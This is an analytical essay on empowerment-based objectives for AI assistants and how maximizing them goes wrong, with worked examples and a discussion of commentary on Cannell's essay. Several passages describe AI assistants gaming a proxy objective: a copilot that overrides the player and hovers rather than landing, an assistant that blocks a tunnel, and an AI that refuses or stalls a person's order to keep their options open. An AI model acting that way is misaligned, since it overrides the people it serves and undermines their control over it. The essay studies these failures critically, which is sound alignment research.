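Continuous space contains infinitely many positions, so a measure that counts them needs a limit on resolution. *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems* (Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues, 2024) sets this limit by adding random error to the agent's observation of the outcome. The larger the error, the further apart two end states must be to count as different. A designer could base the error on what a person can perceive and, as in Garnett's proposal, also ignore differences too small for the person to control. This would remove most of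 the chair's six million positions without any judgement about what matters in life, but it would leave the twenty switches, since anyone can see and set them.

A coarser description can also remove duplicates. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) illustrates its assistant with a robot that controls four doors. The robot opens two, leaves the third shut because the person is too big to fit through it, and leaves the fourth shut because it leads to the same place as a door already open. Counting reachable states therefore correctly treats the red bus and the blue bus as one option, as long as the state records only where the traveller ends up. If the state also records which bus they took, the second bus counts as a new option.

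The designer could solve the switch problem in the same way, by leaving the panel out of the description. This works well if someone knows in advance which variables are idle. But it requires the designer to judge that homes and friends matter and the switches do not, and counting was supposed to make such judgements unnecessary.

### Keeping track of which states are lost

A count does not register which states a person can reach, so gaining one state can hide the loss of another. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind proposed a measure that avoids this. They wanted to penalize an AI agent for damage it causes while doing some other task, so the reachability in question is the agent's own. The penalty compares the current state s with a baseline state b, which represents how things would otherwise have been:

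d(s; b) = (1/|S|) Σₓ max(R(b; x) − R(s; x), 0).

Here |S| is the number of states in the description and R(b; x) is how well the agent can reach state x from b. If delay doesn't matter, R is 1 for a state the agent can certainly reach and 0 for one it cannot. The penalty is then the share of all states that were reachable from the baseline and no longer are. Newly reachable states do not cancel the loss, because the formula ignores gains.

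A worked example of relative reachability has two vases, each intact or broken, which gives four states. The agent can reach all four when both vases are intact. Breaking the first vase makes two of the four unreachable, so the penalty is 1/2. Suppose instead that only the first vase is broken, while in the baseline only the second is. The agent can reach two states from either, so counting reachable states shows no difference. Relative reachability gives a penalty of 1/4, because one of the four states, the one with only the first vase intact, can be reached from the baseline but not from the current state.

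In a small simulated world, this penalty led an agent to take a longer route rather than push a box into a corner, where the box would have been stuck for good. A simpler penalty, based only on whether the agent could return to the baseline state, failed the same test because it treated every irreversible change as equally bad.

But the factor 1/|S| gives every state equal weight, so idle states still count. Suppose a room contains one vase and one idle switch, which the agent can glue permanently. There are eight states, since the vase may be intact or broken, the switch up or down, and the switch free or glued. Breaking the vase leaves four of them reachable, for a penalty of 1/2. Gluing the switch leaves only two, for a penalty of 3/4. An agent forced to do one or the other would break the vase, however much people valued it.

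Krakovna and colleagues suggest replacing the equal weights with a separate weight for each state, possibly learned from human feedback. The heirloom could then count for more than the switch, because people had told the system that heirlooms matter more. They also describe a version for large worlds that gives partial credit for reaching a state similar to the target. This version needs a measure of distance between states, and the designer's choice of measure determines whether two arrangements of the switch panel are close together or far apart.

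### White noise

Discrete and entropic choice also count states that the person doesn't control. Suppose the prisoner has, instead of the switch panel, a screen of twenty pixels, each of which turns black or white at random at every step. The screen also has 1,048,576 possible states, all equally likely, so its entropy is 20 bits. An assistant that maximized either measure would do as well by turning on this screen as by installing the panel, although the prisoner can only watch the screen.

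Empowerment does not have this defect, as Tiomkin and colleagues explain with a similar example of an agent in front of a white-noise television. Mutual information is the variety of outcomes, H(S), minus the variety that remains once the actions are known, H(S|A). This is 20 − 0 = 20 bits for the switch panel and 20 − 20 = 0 bits for the noisy screen. If the prisoner could set half the pixels and the other half stayed random, it would be 20 − 10 = 10 bits.

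Ice on a path has the same effect as the screen, and it does more harm. Someone who always tries to go left at a fork has an entropic choice of zero on dry ground, because they always end up on the left path. If the ground is so slippery that they end up on either path half the time, their entropic choice rises to 1 bit, so an assistant that maximized it would have a reason to pour water on a frosty path.

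Franzmeyer and colleagues did remove one source of spurious variety. The assistant is part of the world, so it could raise the entropy of future states just by moving around. To prevent this, they calculate the leader's entropic choice with the assistant's actions taken as given. This subtracts the variety that the assistant causes, but not variety from the weather or a faulty screen. Their tunnel and door worlds contain no chance events, so this remaining problem could not show up there.

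Subtracting H(S|A) fixes the measure without any judgement about what matters in human life. It requires only a model of what causes what, but that is still demanding, because the assistant has to know which actions are open to the person and what each would lead to.

Du and colleagues wanted an assistant that could learn alongside people in real time, but existing methods of estimating empowerment were too slow. Their method, AvE ("assistance via empowerment"), adds an estimate of the person's empowerment to the assistant's reward. For the tests with people, they replaced that estimate with a proxy, which simulates random action sequences from the current state and measures the variance of the final states. They say this is not an accurate measure of empowerment, although it did help people land a simulated spacecraft.

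The proxy leaves out the H(S|A) term, so wind that scatters the end states raises the score just as steering would. Variance also measures how far apart outcomes are rather than how many there are. Suppose a cart runs on a two-metre track. If random play leaves it at either end equally often, the variance of its position is 1 square metre. If random play leaves it equally often at each of 101 evenly spaced positions along the track, the variance is 0.34 square metres. If the person controls where the cart stops, empowerment ranks the two cases the other way round, at 1 bit and 6.66 bits. Recording the position in centimetres instead of metres also multiplies the variance by 10,000, which could make it outweigh every other variable in the description.

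For a grid world with movable blocks, Du and colleagues instead simulated 1,000 trajectories and took the logarithm of the number of distinct arrangements of the person and the blocks. Only the assistant could move the blocks, which were too heavy for the person, but their positions still counted toward the score. When Franzmeyer and colleagues ran the AvE code in their own two worlds, the assistant opened the door at horizons of two to five steps and stayed out of the tunnel at horizons of one and two, so only a two-step horizon passed both tests. Franzmeyer and colleagues suspect that the proxy mixes the assistant's options with the leader's.

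### Echoes and mirrors

Klyubin and colleagues originally defined empowerment by what an agent can perceive, not by the state of the world. This creates another degenerate optimum. A sequence of T actions, each chosen from k options, can carry at most T × log₂ k bits. Someone who types ten characters on a keyboard with 27 keys therefore has at most 47.5 bits of empowerment, whatever the keyboard is connected to.

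A computer that repeats what the person types reaches that limit, because the person's perceptions then carry all the information in their actions. A library catalogue or a laboratory's control system could at best equal this score, and would usually score lower, because many different inputs would produce the same reply. *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* gives the example of this echo command and also of a mirror, which shows people their own movements. An assistant that maximized this version of empowerment could score very well by surrounding people with mirrors.

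The essay's remedy is to measure the information that actions carry into the state of the world. According to the essay, this "largely avoids these issues" because immediate perceptions are only a small part of that state. It does solve the mirror problem, because the position of the person's arms was already part of the state and seeing it reflected adds no information.

The echo command is harder to get rid of, because text on a screen is also part of the world. If the state description includes the screen, the command scores 47.5 bits again. Leaving out the screen is not enough if the description includes the computer's memory, which may store a record of past commands.

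Salge, Glackin and Polani describe the extreme case, an agent that can sense every action it has taken. Each sequence of actions then leads to a different sensor reading, and empowerment is the logarithm of the number of sequences. In the ten-by-ten maze, five possible actions over five steps give 3,125 sequences, so every cell, even a dead end, scores 11.6 bits. The same happens when empowerment is measured over the state of the world instead of sensor readings, if that state includes a complete log of what the person has done. An assistant could not raise the person's score by moving them somewhere better, or lower it by walling them in, as long as the log kept running.

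So the change of target works only if the state description leaves out such traces. A designer can delete an obvious log, but people leave traces everywhere, such as footprints, bank records and other people's memories. Some of these traces matter a great deal. A published novel, for example, is a record of its author's keystrokes, and being able to write one is surely an option worth having.

Changing the target also loses an advantage of the original version, which counted a person's influence only if it affected what they perceived. Under that version, a switch that controls a lamp in a sealed room would add nothing to their score if they never saw the light. When the target is the state of the world, the switch adds a full bit. Any other effect the person never notices also counts, including the remote consequences of a single footstep in a world that greatly amplifies small differences.

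## Making the world hypersensitive to human actions

Most of what people do has small effects that soon fade. In a hypersensitive world those effects would grow, and standing two centimetres further left this morning could decide where a road runs next year. Empowerment is higher in such a world because differences between actions that would otherwise vanish show up in the later state. Tiomkin and colleagues showed that when actions are small, empowerment depends only on how strongly later states respond to earlier actions, on the noise, and on how forcefully the agent can act. They studied machines that maximize their own empowerment, but the mathematics is the same when an assistant maximizes a person's.

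### Empowerment as sensitivity

If actions are small enough, their effects are roughly proportional to their size. The sensitivity matrix F records how much each part of the later state changes per unit of each earlier action, so the change in outcome is

δx = F δa + η,

where δa is the sequence of small actions and η is random noise with a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution. The noise includes disturbances along the way and errors in observing the result. Engineers call this a linear Gaussian channel. Its capacity is finite only if there is some noise and the actions have limited power, where power P is the sum of their average squared sizes.

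A standard technique, singular value decomposition, splits F into independent directions. In each direction, one pattern of actions moves the state in one particular way, and the singular value sᵢ is the factor by which the world amplifies that pattern. If the noise has variance 1 in every direction,

capacity = max ½ Σ log₂(1 + sᵢ² pᵢ), with every pᵢ ≥ 0 and Σ pᵢ = P.

Here pᵢ is the power the agent puts into direction i. The best division of power is pᵢ = max(0, ν − 1/sᵢ²), where ν is set so that the shares add up to P. This is called water-filling, because the power is distributed like water poured into a vessel with an uneven floor, which fills first where the floor is lowest and amplification is greatest. With singular values of 2 and 1, the floor heights 1/sᵢ² are 0.25 and 1. If P is 0.75, all of it goes into the first direction and gives 1 bit. If P is 2.75, the water level ν rises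 to 2, which puts 1.75 into the first direction and 1 into the second, for a total of 2 bits.

Tiomkin and colleagues print this formula with plain singular values instead of squared ones, as does *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization* (2020). The values should be squared, because tripling a signal's size multiplies its power by nine. *A Unified Framework for Empowerment and Predictive Control* (Chung, Shah and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which F appears twice, which produces the squares. Leaving them out roughly halves the reward for strong amplification, but the reward has no upper limit either way.

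Doubling every singular value raises capacity as much as quadrupling the agent's power. So an assistant that cannot make a person stronger can still raise their empowerment by making the world respond more to their actions.

### The upright pendulum

A Lyapunov exponent is the long-run rate at which a small disturbance to a system grows or shrinks. Tiomkin and colleagues define control Lyapunov exponents, which cover only the disturbances that an agent's own actions can cause. If D is the sensitivity of the state after k steps to a single action at the start, the exponents are the limits, as k grows, of

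(1/2k) ln(eigenvalues of D Dᵀ).

Tiomkin and colleagues leave out the 2, which doubles every exponent but keeps their order. A positive exponent means that the effect of an action grows exponentially.

Their main example is a rigid pendulum one metre long with a one-kilogram weight. When it is upright, gravity pulls it further in whichever direction it starts to lean, and the exponent is √9.8, or 3.13 per second. When it hangs down, gravity pulls it back towards the bottom, and without friction the exponent is zero. Half a second after a small push, the upright pendulum has moved 2.3 times as far as the hanging one. After one second, it has moved 11 times as far as the same push could ever move the hanging one.

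The simulated agent started with the pendulum hanging down and could apply a torque of at most 1 newton metre, about a tenth of what it takes to hold the pendulum out horizontally. It chose each action to increase its empowerment over the next half second. After about 13 seconds of swinging back and forth, it brought the pendulum upright and kept it there with very small corrections, although it received no reward for doing so. The same method balanced a double pendulum and a pole on a moving cart.

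Sensitivity is useful here, since a body balanced on its feet can move off in any direction with less effort than one lying on the floor. But these controllers have an accurate model of the machine and correct its motion many times a second. Chung and colleagues found that sensitivity helped most when combined with a goal. With one planning method, a controller that maximized only empowerment never kept a double pendulum upright, nor did one rewarded only for success, but one that combined the two objectives did so 86% of the time.

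*Emergence of Physical Intelligence via Controllable Information Production* (Shah and Tiomkin, 2026) goes further and rewards the growth of disturbances directly. With this objective, a simulated humanoid hanging by its feet reached 93% of its full upright height, compared with 40% for empowerment. Shah and Tiomkin call the result the edge of controllable chaos. However, they maximize how fast disturbances grow when nobody corrects them, and the formula has no term for what the agent's actions can affect. In another test, an agent controlling a ball in a box kept it away from the walls, because they absorbed half the ball's speed on impact and so damped disturbances.

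### One nudge in a world that doubles

A simple example shows how much an assistant could gain by making the world less stable. A person nudges some quantity once, with an average squared size of 1. The quantity then doubles at every step, so after k steps the nudge has grown by a factor of 2ᵏ and its power by 4ᵏ. If the only noise is an error of variance 1 in reading the final value,

capacity = ½ log₂(1 + 4ᵏ).

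This is almost exactly k bits, or 10 bits after ten steps. If the quantity stayed the same size instead of doubling, the person's same single nudge would give a capacity of 0.5 bits however long one waited.

Noise in the world itself makes a large difference, because doubling amplifies earlier disturbances along with the nudge. If a new disturbance of variance 1 enters at every step, the accumulated noise after k steps has variance

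1 + 4 + 16 + … + 4ᵏ⁻¹ = (4ᵏ − 1)/3.

The signal-to-noise ratio is then 3 × 4ᵏ/(4ᵏ − 1). As k grows, this ratio falls towards 3, so capacity falls towards ½ log₂ 4 = 1 bit. Without doubling, the noise has variance k and capacity is ½ log₂(1 + 1/k).

| Steps after the nudge | Doubling, noise only in the reading | Doubling, noise at every step | No doubling, noise at every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.16 bits | 1.16 bits | 0.50 bits |
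| 5 | 5.00 bits | 1.00 bit | 0.13 bits |
| 10 | 10.00 bits | 1.00 bit | 0.07 bits |

Noise therefore removes most of the benefit of doubling, but an incentive to amplify remains, because after ten steps the person still has about 15 times as much empowerment as they would without doubling. Stronger amplification also raises the limit. If the quantity grows by a factor of g at each step, capacity approaches log₂ g, which is 2 bits for a factor of 4 and 10 bits for a factor of 1,024.

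Tiomkin and colleagues consider whether maximizing empowerment could make a system unstable. They do not expect "runaway solutions", because the agents usually have limited power, but they leave the formal analysis for later. Their expectation is reasonable for an agent that controls a pendulum and cannot change gravity, but an assistant may be able to change F itself. A limit on the person's power then gives no protection, because the assistant can get around it, most obviously by amplifying the effects of the person's actions.

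The person in the example acts only once, whereas real people correct their course as they go. Ordinary empowerment ignores this, because it considers only sequences of actions fixed in advance. *Process empowerment for robust intrinsic motivation* (Tiomkin, Salge and Polani, 2025) illustrates the problem with a robot on a narrow bridge in a gusty wind. Ordinary empowerment falls as the robot moves onto the bridge, because a robot following a fixed script would often be blown into the water. The paper's new measure, process empowerment, accounts for the robot's ability to react to each gust, and it rises steadily as the robot crosses towards the open ground on the far side.

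However, process empowerment also includes the information that observed intermediate states carry about the final state, whether or not the agent caused those states. In the doubling example with noise at every step, a person who cannot act at all has 9.2 bits of process empowerment after ten steps. The paper acknowledges that the measure includes such noise and notes that dropping one term from the formula would separate the noise from the agent's influence.

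People who rely on feedback must also give a more sensitive world more attention just to keep it as it is. By the data-rate theorem, a standard result in control theory, anyone who wants to keep a quantity that doubles at each step within bounds must receive at least one bit of information about it per step.

### Influence without foresight

Even without noise, a person can have great influence over the world but no control over it. Suppose a panel of 20 switches determines how a city's homes, workplaces and streets are arranged, and each of the 2²⁰ possible settings produces a different arrangement. The rule linking settings to arrangements never changes, but it is so scrambled that flipping one switch may rearrange the whole city. The person at the panel still has 20 bits of empowerment.

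Everyone in the city has strong reasons to care how these switches are set, but a person who doesn't know the rule cannot use them to bring about anything in particular. If they want one specific arrangement, any setting they choose has a 1 in 1,048,576 chance of producing it. If one arrangement in a hundred would satisfy them, they have a 1% chance, the same as if a machine had set the switches at random.

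They could try to learn the rule by experiment. If each switch controlled one feature of the city, they would need only about 20 trials. With a scrambled rule, each trial reveals one arrangement and gives no clue to the others. Trying every setting at one a minute would take two years, and everyone would have to live through each arrangement.

The scrambling makes no difference to empowerment because mutual information doesn't change when someone relabels the actions or the outcomes one for one. It measures how well an observer who knew the rule could work out the switch settings by looking at the city. Catenacci Volpi and Polani, in *Goal-Directed Empowerment*, similarly describe empowerment as the ability to inject information into the environment through one's actions and recapture it through one's sensors. To control the city, a person must instead work out which setting produces the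 arrangement they want. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) treats a lack of variety and a failed control loop as separate ways to lose control. The person at the panel has plenty of variety, but their control loop fails because they cannot choose settings based on what they want.

This problem is less serious when an agent calculates its own empowerment from what it has learned. Salge and Polani note that uncertainty lowers such a score in the same way whether it comes from randomness in the world or from gaps in the agent's model. An agent that knew it didn't understand the switches would score itself near zero. But an assistant calculating a person's empowerment uses its own model, not the person's. If the assistant has worked out the rule, it calculates 20 bits, even though the person knows no more than before.

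### An assistant that does the amplifying

An assistant can make the world more sensitive to people's actions by responding to them itself, without unstable physics or a specially wired city. Salge and Polani propose that a robot should maximize transfer empowerment, the capacity of the channel from a person's actions to the robot's sensors. They introduced it partly to keep a robot from drifting away from the person it serves. In one of their simulations, the robot copies the person's movements whenever it can see the person, which raises transfer empowerment in places with a clear line of sight.

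They point out that the calculation depends on whether the robot responds consistently, not on how closely its response matches the person's action. A robot that responds consistently amplifies the person's effect on the world. They see this as an advantage because people can learn how a reliable robot reacts and direct it with simple gestures, without the robot having to understand language.

That works well with a few distinct responses, but the measure also rewards arrangements that nobody could learn. Suppose a robot can distinguish 1,024 positions of a person's hand and has a different response to each, such as moving a particular object or sending a particular message. Transfer empowerment is then 10 bits for a single gesture, as much as ten steps of doubling without noise, whether the responses follow a sensible order or a random table. The person can learn a sensible order in a few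 tries, for example if moving the hand further right makes the room warmer, but would have to memorize 1,024 separate facts to learn a random table.

The robot might also respond to behavior the person never meant as a signal, such as a shift in posture or a pause between words. If its model includes these as actions, responding consistently to each one raises the score.

### Why people want insulation from their own slips

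People work hard to make the world less sensitive to what they do. Guard rails, childproof caps and spelling correction make different actions lead to the same result. This lowers empowerment if the state description includes the lost differences. A spelling corrector that turns every string of ten characters into one of 50,000 words cuts the typist's empowerment from 47.5 bits to at most 15.6, yet most people type what they mean more reliably with the corrector on.

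A designer could allow for slips by treating them as noise between what a person intends and what they do. Suppose an intended movement has an average squared size of 1, the person's hand adds a random tremor a tenth as large, and an assistant amplifies the resulting movement by a factor of G. With an error of variance 1 in reading the outcome,

capacity = ½ log₂(1 + G²/(0.01G² + 1)).

This comes to 0.50 bits without amplification, 2.84 bits at a factor of 10, 3.32 bits at 100 and 3.33 bits at 1,000. Amplification magnifies the tremor as much as the intended action, so there is almost nothing to gain beyond a factor of about 100. But the score never goes down, because capacity depends on the ratio of intended to accidental effects, which amplification doesn't reduce. The assistant therefore has no reason to avoid a factor of 1,000, even though the harm from an accident depends on its size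 and the tremor alone would typically move the outcome by 100 units, ten times as far as at a factor of 100.

Maximizing empowerment protects people from some accidents. Salge and Polani describe an agent near a cliff that would survive a fall but have a long climb back. If its movements are noisy, maximizing empowerment moves it slightly away from the edge, because it might fall by accident and then have fewer options. This protection only covers accidents that reduce a person's influence. In the scrambled city, someone who brushes against a switch might lose their home, their job and most of their friends, but they would still have 20 bits of empowerment because the panel still works.

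Other people also need protection. Suppose two residents have 20 switches each, and each pattern of matches between their switches produces a different arrangement of the city. Either resident has 20 bits of influence if the other's settings are fixed and known, but neither has any if both set their switches at random without telling each other. An assistant that calculated each person's empowerment with the other's settings held fixed would get a total of 40 bits, although the city has only 2²⁰ possible arrangements. Salge and Polani note that control over a shared variable is limited, so if one agent has all of it, the other has none.

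### Coarser outcomes, sensitivity penalties and foreseeability

The simplest fix is to measure outcomes more coarsely by adding observation noise, but amplification can overcome any fixed amount of noise. If the reading error in the doubling example is 1,024 times as large, the nudge needs 20 steps instead of ten to carry 10 bits. Coarsening doesn't help with the scrambled city either, because the differences between its arrangements are large. Grouping the arrangements into 16 types would cut the score to 4 bits, but the person still wouldn't know which setting led to which type.

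A coarse description must also leave some things out. Salge and Polani suggest choosing mainly sensors that relate to "capabilities worth preserving". This is sensible, but the designer must then decide what is worth preserving. Ignoring differences too small for a person to control, as with the prisoner's chair, requires only facts about human skill. It would remove the effect of standing two centimetres to the left, but not the effect of the 20 switches.

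Another possibility is to penalize sensitivity directly. The difficulty is that empowerment over small actions is itself a measure of sensitivity, so the penalty works against the quantity it is supposed to correct. Suppose an assistant chooses an amplification factor G to maximize

½ log₂(1 + G²) − cG,

where c is the strength of the penalty. The best factor is about 14 if c is 0.1 and about 144 if c is 0.01. The designer who picks the penalty has in effect picked the amplification. A single penalty would also treat all sensitivity alike, whereas people want a light press on an emergency stop button to have a very large effect and a light press on a car's steering wheel to have a small one. Setting different penalties for different cases requires a judgement about which small actions should have large consequences.

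Foreseeability is the most promising of these repairs. It would count an outcome as an option only to the extent that the person can predict which action leads to it. The simplest version calculates capacity from the person's beliefs about the rule instead of from the true rule. A person who thinks that every setting of the switches is equally likely to produce any arrangement then has 0 bits. But someone who is certain of a wrong rule has the full 20 bits, so the beliefs must also be correct. This leads to something like Garnett's test, under which people are free to do what they would succeed in doing if they tried. Heitzig and Potham's goal-based measure also gives the scrambled city no credit, and they expect a system that maximizes it to offer people many options but not an overwhelming number.

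This repair needs a detailed model of what people know and can work out, which is mostly a matter of fact. But the designer also has to decide how much of an outcome a person must foresee, and that is a value judgment. Someone who emigrates, has a child or begins a research project can predict very little of what will follow, so a strict test would treat these choices much like the city's switches. A looser test might require people to foresee only the important features, such as whether they will be able to find work or come back, but then someone has to decide which features are important. Even the strictest version, like Garnett's test, accepts trivial options, such as 20 labelled switches that each control a small lamp.

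## Options kept open and never used

A measure of what a person could do can go wrong even when an assistant offers only options that the person understands, can carry out and has good reason to care about, such as careers, journeys and marriages. This is because the measure adds nothing to the score when the person actually takes one.

Salge and Polani describe an agent at the top of a cliff. If its movements are exact, it may prefer to stand at the edge, because the option to jump raises the score of that position. It never jumps, because it chooses each move by comparing the scores of the positions it could move to, and the foot of the cliff scores badly because of the long climb back.

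Keeping options open without using them does no harm if the agent has nothing else to do. But an assistant that maximized a paraglider's empowerment would have reason to drive them up the mountain, check their equipment and then stop them from taking off.

### Why commitment lowers the score

Someone who can choose any one of four lifetime jobs has 2 bits of empowerment. Once they accept one, they have 0 bits, even if they love the work.

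Any irreversible choice also lowers the score if nothing happens by chance and the horizon is unlimited. Before taking a step, a person can already reach every state they could reach after it. If the step is irreversible, they can't return to the state they left, so the number of reachable states falls by at least one. There are exceptions when the horizon is limited, because an irreversible step can bring distant states within range. Emigrating, for example, may give someone more options over the next five years than staying would. But a choice that someone makes for its own sake, and that leads to nothing further, lowers the score at any horizon.

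Counting goals instead of states doesn't change this. Heitzig and Potham give a goal that a person has reached full credit, the same as one that they could certainly reach at once. Apart from a small discount for delay, the person with four jobs to choose from still drops from 2 bits to 0 after taking one.

### A copilot that would not land

Du and colleagues ran into this problem in an experiment with Lunar Lander, a video game in which a player fires three thrusters to set a spacecraft down between two flags. People find it very hard. In this version, the player shared control with a software copilot that could not see the flags but could see the player's last 20 actions. The copilot learned by trial and error from the reward

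R = (reward for landing at the flags) + c × (estimate of the player's empowerment),

where c sets how much empowerment counts. The estimate was the variance proxy described earlier.

They first tested the copilot with four simulated pilots, each with a different fault. They tried values of c from 0.00001 to 10, and 0.001 worked best. The table gives the percentage of successful landings with the best copilot of each type.

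| Simulated pilot | No copilot | Copilot without empowerment term | Copilot with empowerment term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 0 | 5.9 | 9.7 |
| Repeats its last action 85% of the time | 11.9 | 38.4 | 37.3 |
| Takes a wrong action 30% of the time | 11.6 | 8.5 | 30.7 |
| Steers sideways only | 0 | 2.8 | 10.8 |

Twenty people then played 50 rounds with each type of copilot, without knowing how the two differed. They landed successfully 17% of the time without the empowerment term and 33% of the time with it. With the term, they also agreed more strongly that the copilot made parts of the task easier (6.4 against 5.55 on a seven-point scale). They reported more control over the lander too, but that difference was not significant after correcting for the number of questions. Their comments suggest that the copilot slowed and steadied the craft but reduced their sideways control, and that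 most of them could work with this.

The benefit depended on keeping c small. As Du and colleagues increased c, the copilot focused more on stability, and when c was too high it overrode the player and hovered. A hovering craft can still go anywhere, but coming to rest on the ground ends the game.

A NeurIPS reviewer of Du and colleagues' paper had predicted this, asking whether the empowerment term gave the copilot an incentive to prevent the landing, since the possible end points bunch together as the craft nears its goal. Du and colleagues agreed that this could happen and said that the landing reward was necessary for that reason. They added that empowerment can mislead an assistant whenever people have to lose some of it to reach their goal, as when the goal is inside a tunnel. Franzmeyer and colleagues' assistant blocked the mouth of a tunnel in that situation.

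So the experiment supports adding a small empowerment term to a known task, but the copilot got worse as it came closer to maximizing empowerment alone.

### Money that never gets spent

Charlie Steiner raised a more general form of the same objection in a comment on Jacob Cannell's *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022). He wrote that an AI that just wants a person to be powerful doesn't care what they might use the power for, and is even "against me doing those things, because I might spend my power on them".

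Cannell agreed that a long-term objective favours saving over spending, but saw this as a difference in time scale, not values. On this view, maximizing a person's empowerment and pursuing their real values lead to the same path in the long run, and conflict only if the person plans less far ahead than the assistant or discounts the future more heavily. A designer could then reduce the conflict by matching the assistant's discount rate to the person's.

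Suppose a woman has no money except a bond that will pay €64,000 in ten years, or €16,000 if she cashes it in today. For simplicity, suppose also that having n thousand euros in hand lets her bring about n different outcomes, and that having none leaves her with one.

With a horizon of one year, cashing in the bond scores 4 bits and keeping it scores 0, so the assistant advises her to cash it in and lose three-quarters of its value. The assistant advises her to wait if the horizon is ten years, because keeping the bond then scores 6 bits and cashing it in scores 4.

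Ten years later she has her €64,000 and wants to spend €16,000 of it on a voyage. A new bond would again quadruple her money in ten years. If she goes, she will have €192,000 by then, or 7.58 bits. If she stays at home, she will have €256,000, or 8 bits. The assistant advises against the voyage. It will give the same advice every time the question comes up, so if she follows it, she will die with the money unspent.

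Shortening the horizon doesn't help here either, because the voyage also leaves her with less money next year. An assistant with a one-year horizon still has reason to object unless the bill comes after that year, for example because she has borrowed the money. A short horizon therefore makes the assistant neglect her future without making it more willing to let her use what she has.

A discount rate replaces the sudden cut-off with weights that decline gradually. Suppose the assistant adds up her bits year by year, multiplying the figure for year t by βᵗ, where β is between 0 and 1. If she leaves the money alone afterwards, cashing in the bond gives 4 bits a year from the start, and keeping it gives nothing for ten years and then 6 bits a year. Keeping it is better if

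6β¹⁰ > 4,

which requires β to be above about 0.96. A designer who discounts the future by more than about 4% a year therefore has her cash in the bond at a quarter of its value. But no discount rate favours the voyage. It lowers her score in every later year and raises it in none, so no set of positive weights can produce a gain.

Choosing β means deciding how much freedom someone should give up in their thirties to have more in their forties. Salge and Polani call the time horizon the central free parameter of empowerment and compare the problem to lawmaking, such as environmental policy that restricts what people may do now to limit damage later. People disagree about such laws because they disagree about what matters, and a designer who sets β takes a side. Copying the person's own rate, as Cannell suggests, leaves the decision to them, but the assistant then has to learn something about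 their values. Cannell also warns that too much tuning of this kind stops empowerment from matching long-term values.

That agreement is the basis of Cannell's whole argument. If P is a person's power in a given state of the world and V is how much they value that state, the claim is that

the plan that maximizes Σ βᵗP ≈ the plan that maximizes Σ βᵗV, as β approaches 1,

for a wide class of values. There is something to this, since a patient person with almost any ambition would begin by gathering resources. But two plans can be nearly identical and still differ in the only step that matters. Suppose the woman has five decades left and her enjoyment is proportional to what she spends. If she is patient enough, her best plan is to save for four decades and spend everything in the fifth. The plan that maximizes her power has her save for four decades and then keep the money. The plans agree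 for 80% of her remaining life, and she gets no enjoyment from the second.

### Submarine trips and protesters

Stephen Zhao, another commenter, argued that people sometimes want to commit to a decision and accept its consequences, even though doing so reduces their power. Zhao's examples were tourists who take a submarine deep into the ocean and environmentalists who volunteer to be tied to a tree. Zhao also cited the hovering copilot as evidence that the problem occurs in practice.

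Cannell argued that the lander hovers because the game is so short. If the craft had limited fuel, a crash killed the pilot, and a safe landing led to years of life on a mission, then maximizing empowerment over those years would mean landing safely. This is correct, and it applies to many real commitments. Medical training takes years and closes off other careers, but the options it opens later make up for this. However, the argument works because it makes landing a way to get further options. In the game, the person wants to land even if nothing follows from it, and the same is true of much of what people want in life.

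Cannell also argued that when people seem to spend power, they are usually converting it from one kind to another. The submarine passenger gives up money and gains knowledge and a good story to tell, which helps them socially. In the bond example, the voyage takes a quarter of the woman's money. Since logarithmic scores add across independent parts of life, she breaks even only if the friends and knowledge she gains increase her other possible outcomes by a third. She might gain that much, but the assistant would value the voyage just as highly if she hated every minute of it, and it would prefer a cheaper one that produced the same stories. A protester may likewise exchange freedom of movement for political influence, but an assistant that considers only the exchange has no reason to support a protest that will probably fail.

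Cannell accepts that some spending isn't conversion, such as an expensive meal eaten alone at home, which is why the essay's title has the word "almost" in it. For such cases, Cannell would have the assistant learn what people value in the short term and use empowerment only for the long term.

### A considered wish to die

The commenter JenniferRM imagined someone who spends 500 years climbing mountains, proving theorems and skiing on the moons of Saturn, then decides to die and holds a ceremony. Death permanently reduces a person's empowerment to zero, so maximizing empowerment rules it out at any time horizon or discount rate. Cannell agreed that this choice would always go against the goal of an AI devoted only to the person's empowerment, but added that the AI might by then have made the person too powerful for that to matter.

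Cannell then argued that preventing suicide counts in favour of empowerment, because any properly aligned AI would also prevent it. In Cannell's example, a cosmic ray gives Bob, a happy man, a benign tumour that makes him suicidal. Before the tumour, Bob would have wanted someone to prevent this, and afterwards he would probably accept a cure if one were available. Cannell says most people who want to die are suffering and would rather end the suffering and live.

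This is a strong argument for protecting Bob and the many people like him. It doesn't apply to JenniferRM's example, in which there is nothing a cure could fix. Another commenter noted that several countries allow euthanasia, so some societies accept that a wish to die can deserve respect. Empowerment is measured the same way in both cases, regardless of why someone wants to give up their options.

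JenniferRM also pointed out that the problem extends beyond death. An AI that maximizes someone's power would oppose any choice that left them with slightly less than the maximum. A person who has to overpower the AI or bargain with it to get what they want has already lost control of it. Cannell replied that such an AI would want to give people more power, including power over the AI itself.

Both of them have a point, because the assistant's incentive changes over time. A policy of refusing a certain order lowers the person's score from the start, because they never have that option. Once they have given the order, however, refusing keeps all their other options open, so an assistant that recalculates at that moment has a reason to refuse, or at least to stall. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) expect their robot to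 delay an irreversible action but eventually obey, because the delay lets the person keep the power to decide for longer. The length of the delay depends partly on the discount rate, which the designer chooses.

### Adding a task or a goal

Since changing the horizon never gives credit for using an option, a repair has to add something that does. The lunar-lander reward does this in the simplest way. The copilot has reason to let the craft land whenever the landing reward is greater than c times the loss of empowerment, so c sets how much landing reward it takes to offset the loss of one unit of empowerment. Cannell attributed the hovering to a badly chosen setting, of the kind that disrupts most machine-learning systems. Zhao answered that a quantity isn't safe to maximize if it does harm when given too much weight. I think Zhao is right, although Cannell is also right that a good setting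 exists. Du and colleagues found it by counting landings, which they could do because everyone agrees on what counts as success in Lunar Lander.

Catenacci Volpi and Polani combine the two aims more carefully, in a measure of an agent's own options. Goal-directed empowerment is ordinary empowerment restricted to ways of acting that do well enough at a given goal:

max I(Aⁿ; Sₜ₊ₙ), over distributions of Aⁿ with E[Q(s, Aⁿ)] ≥ q.

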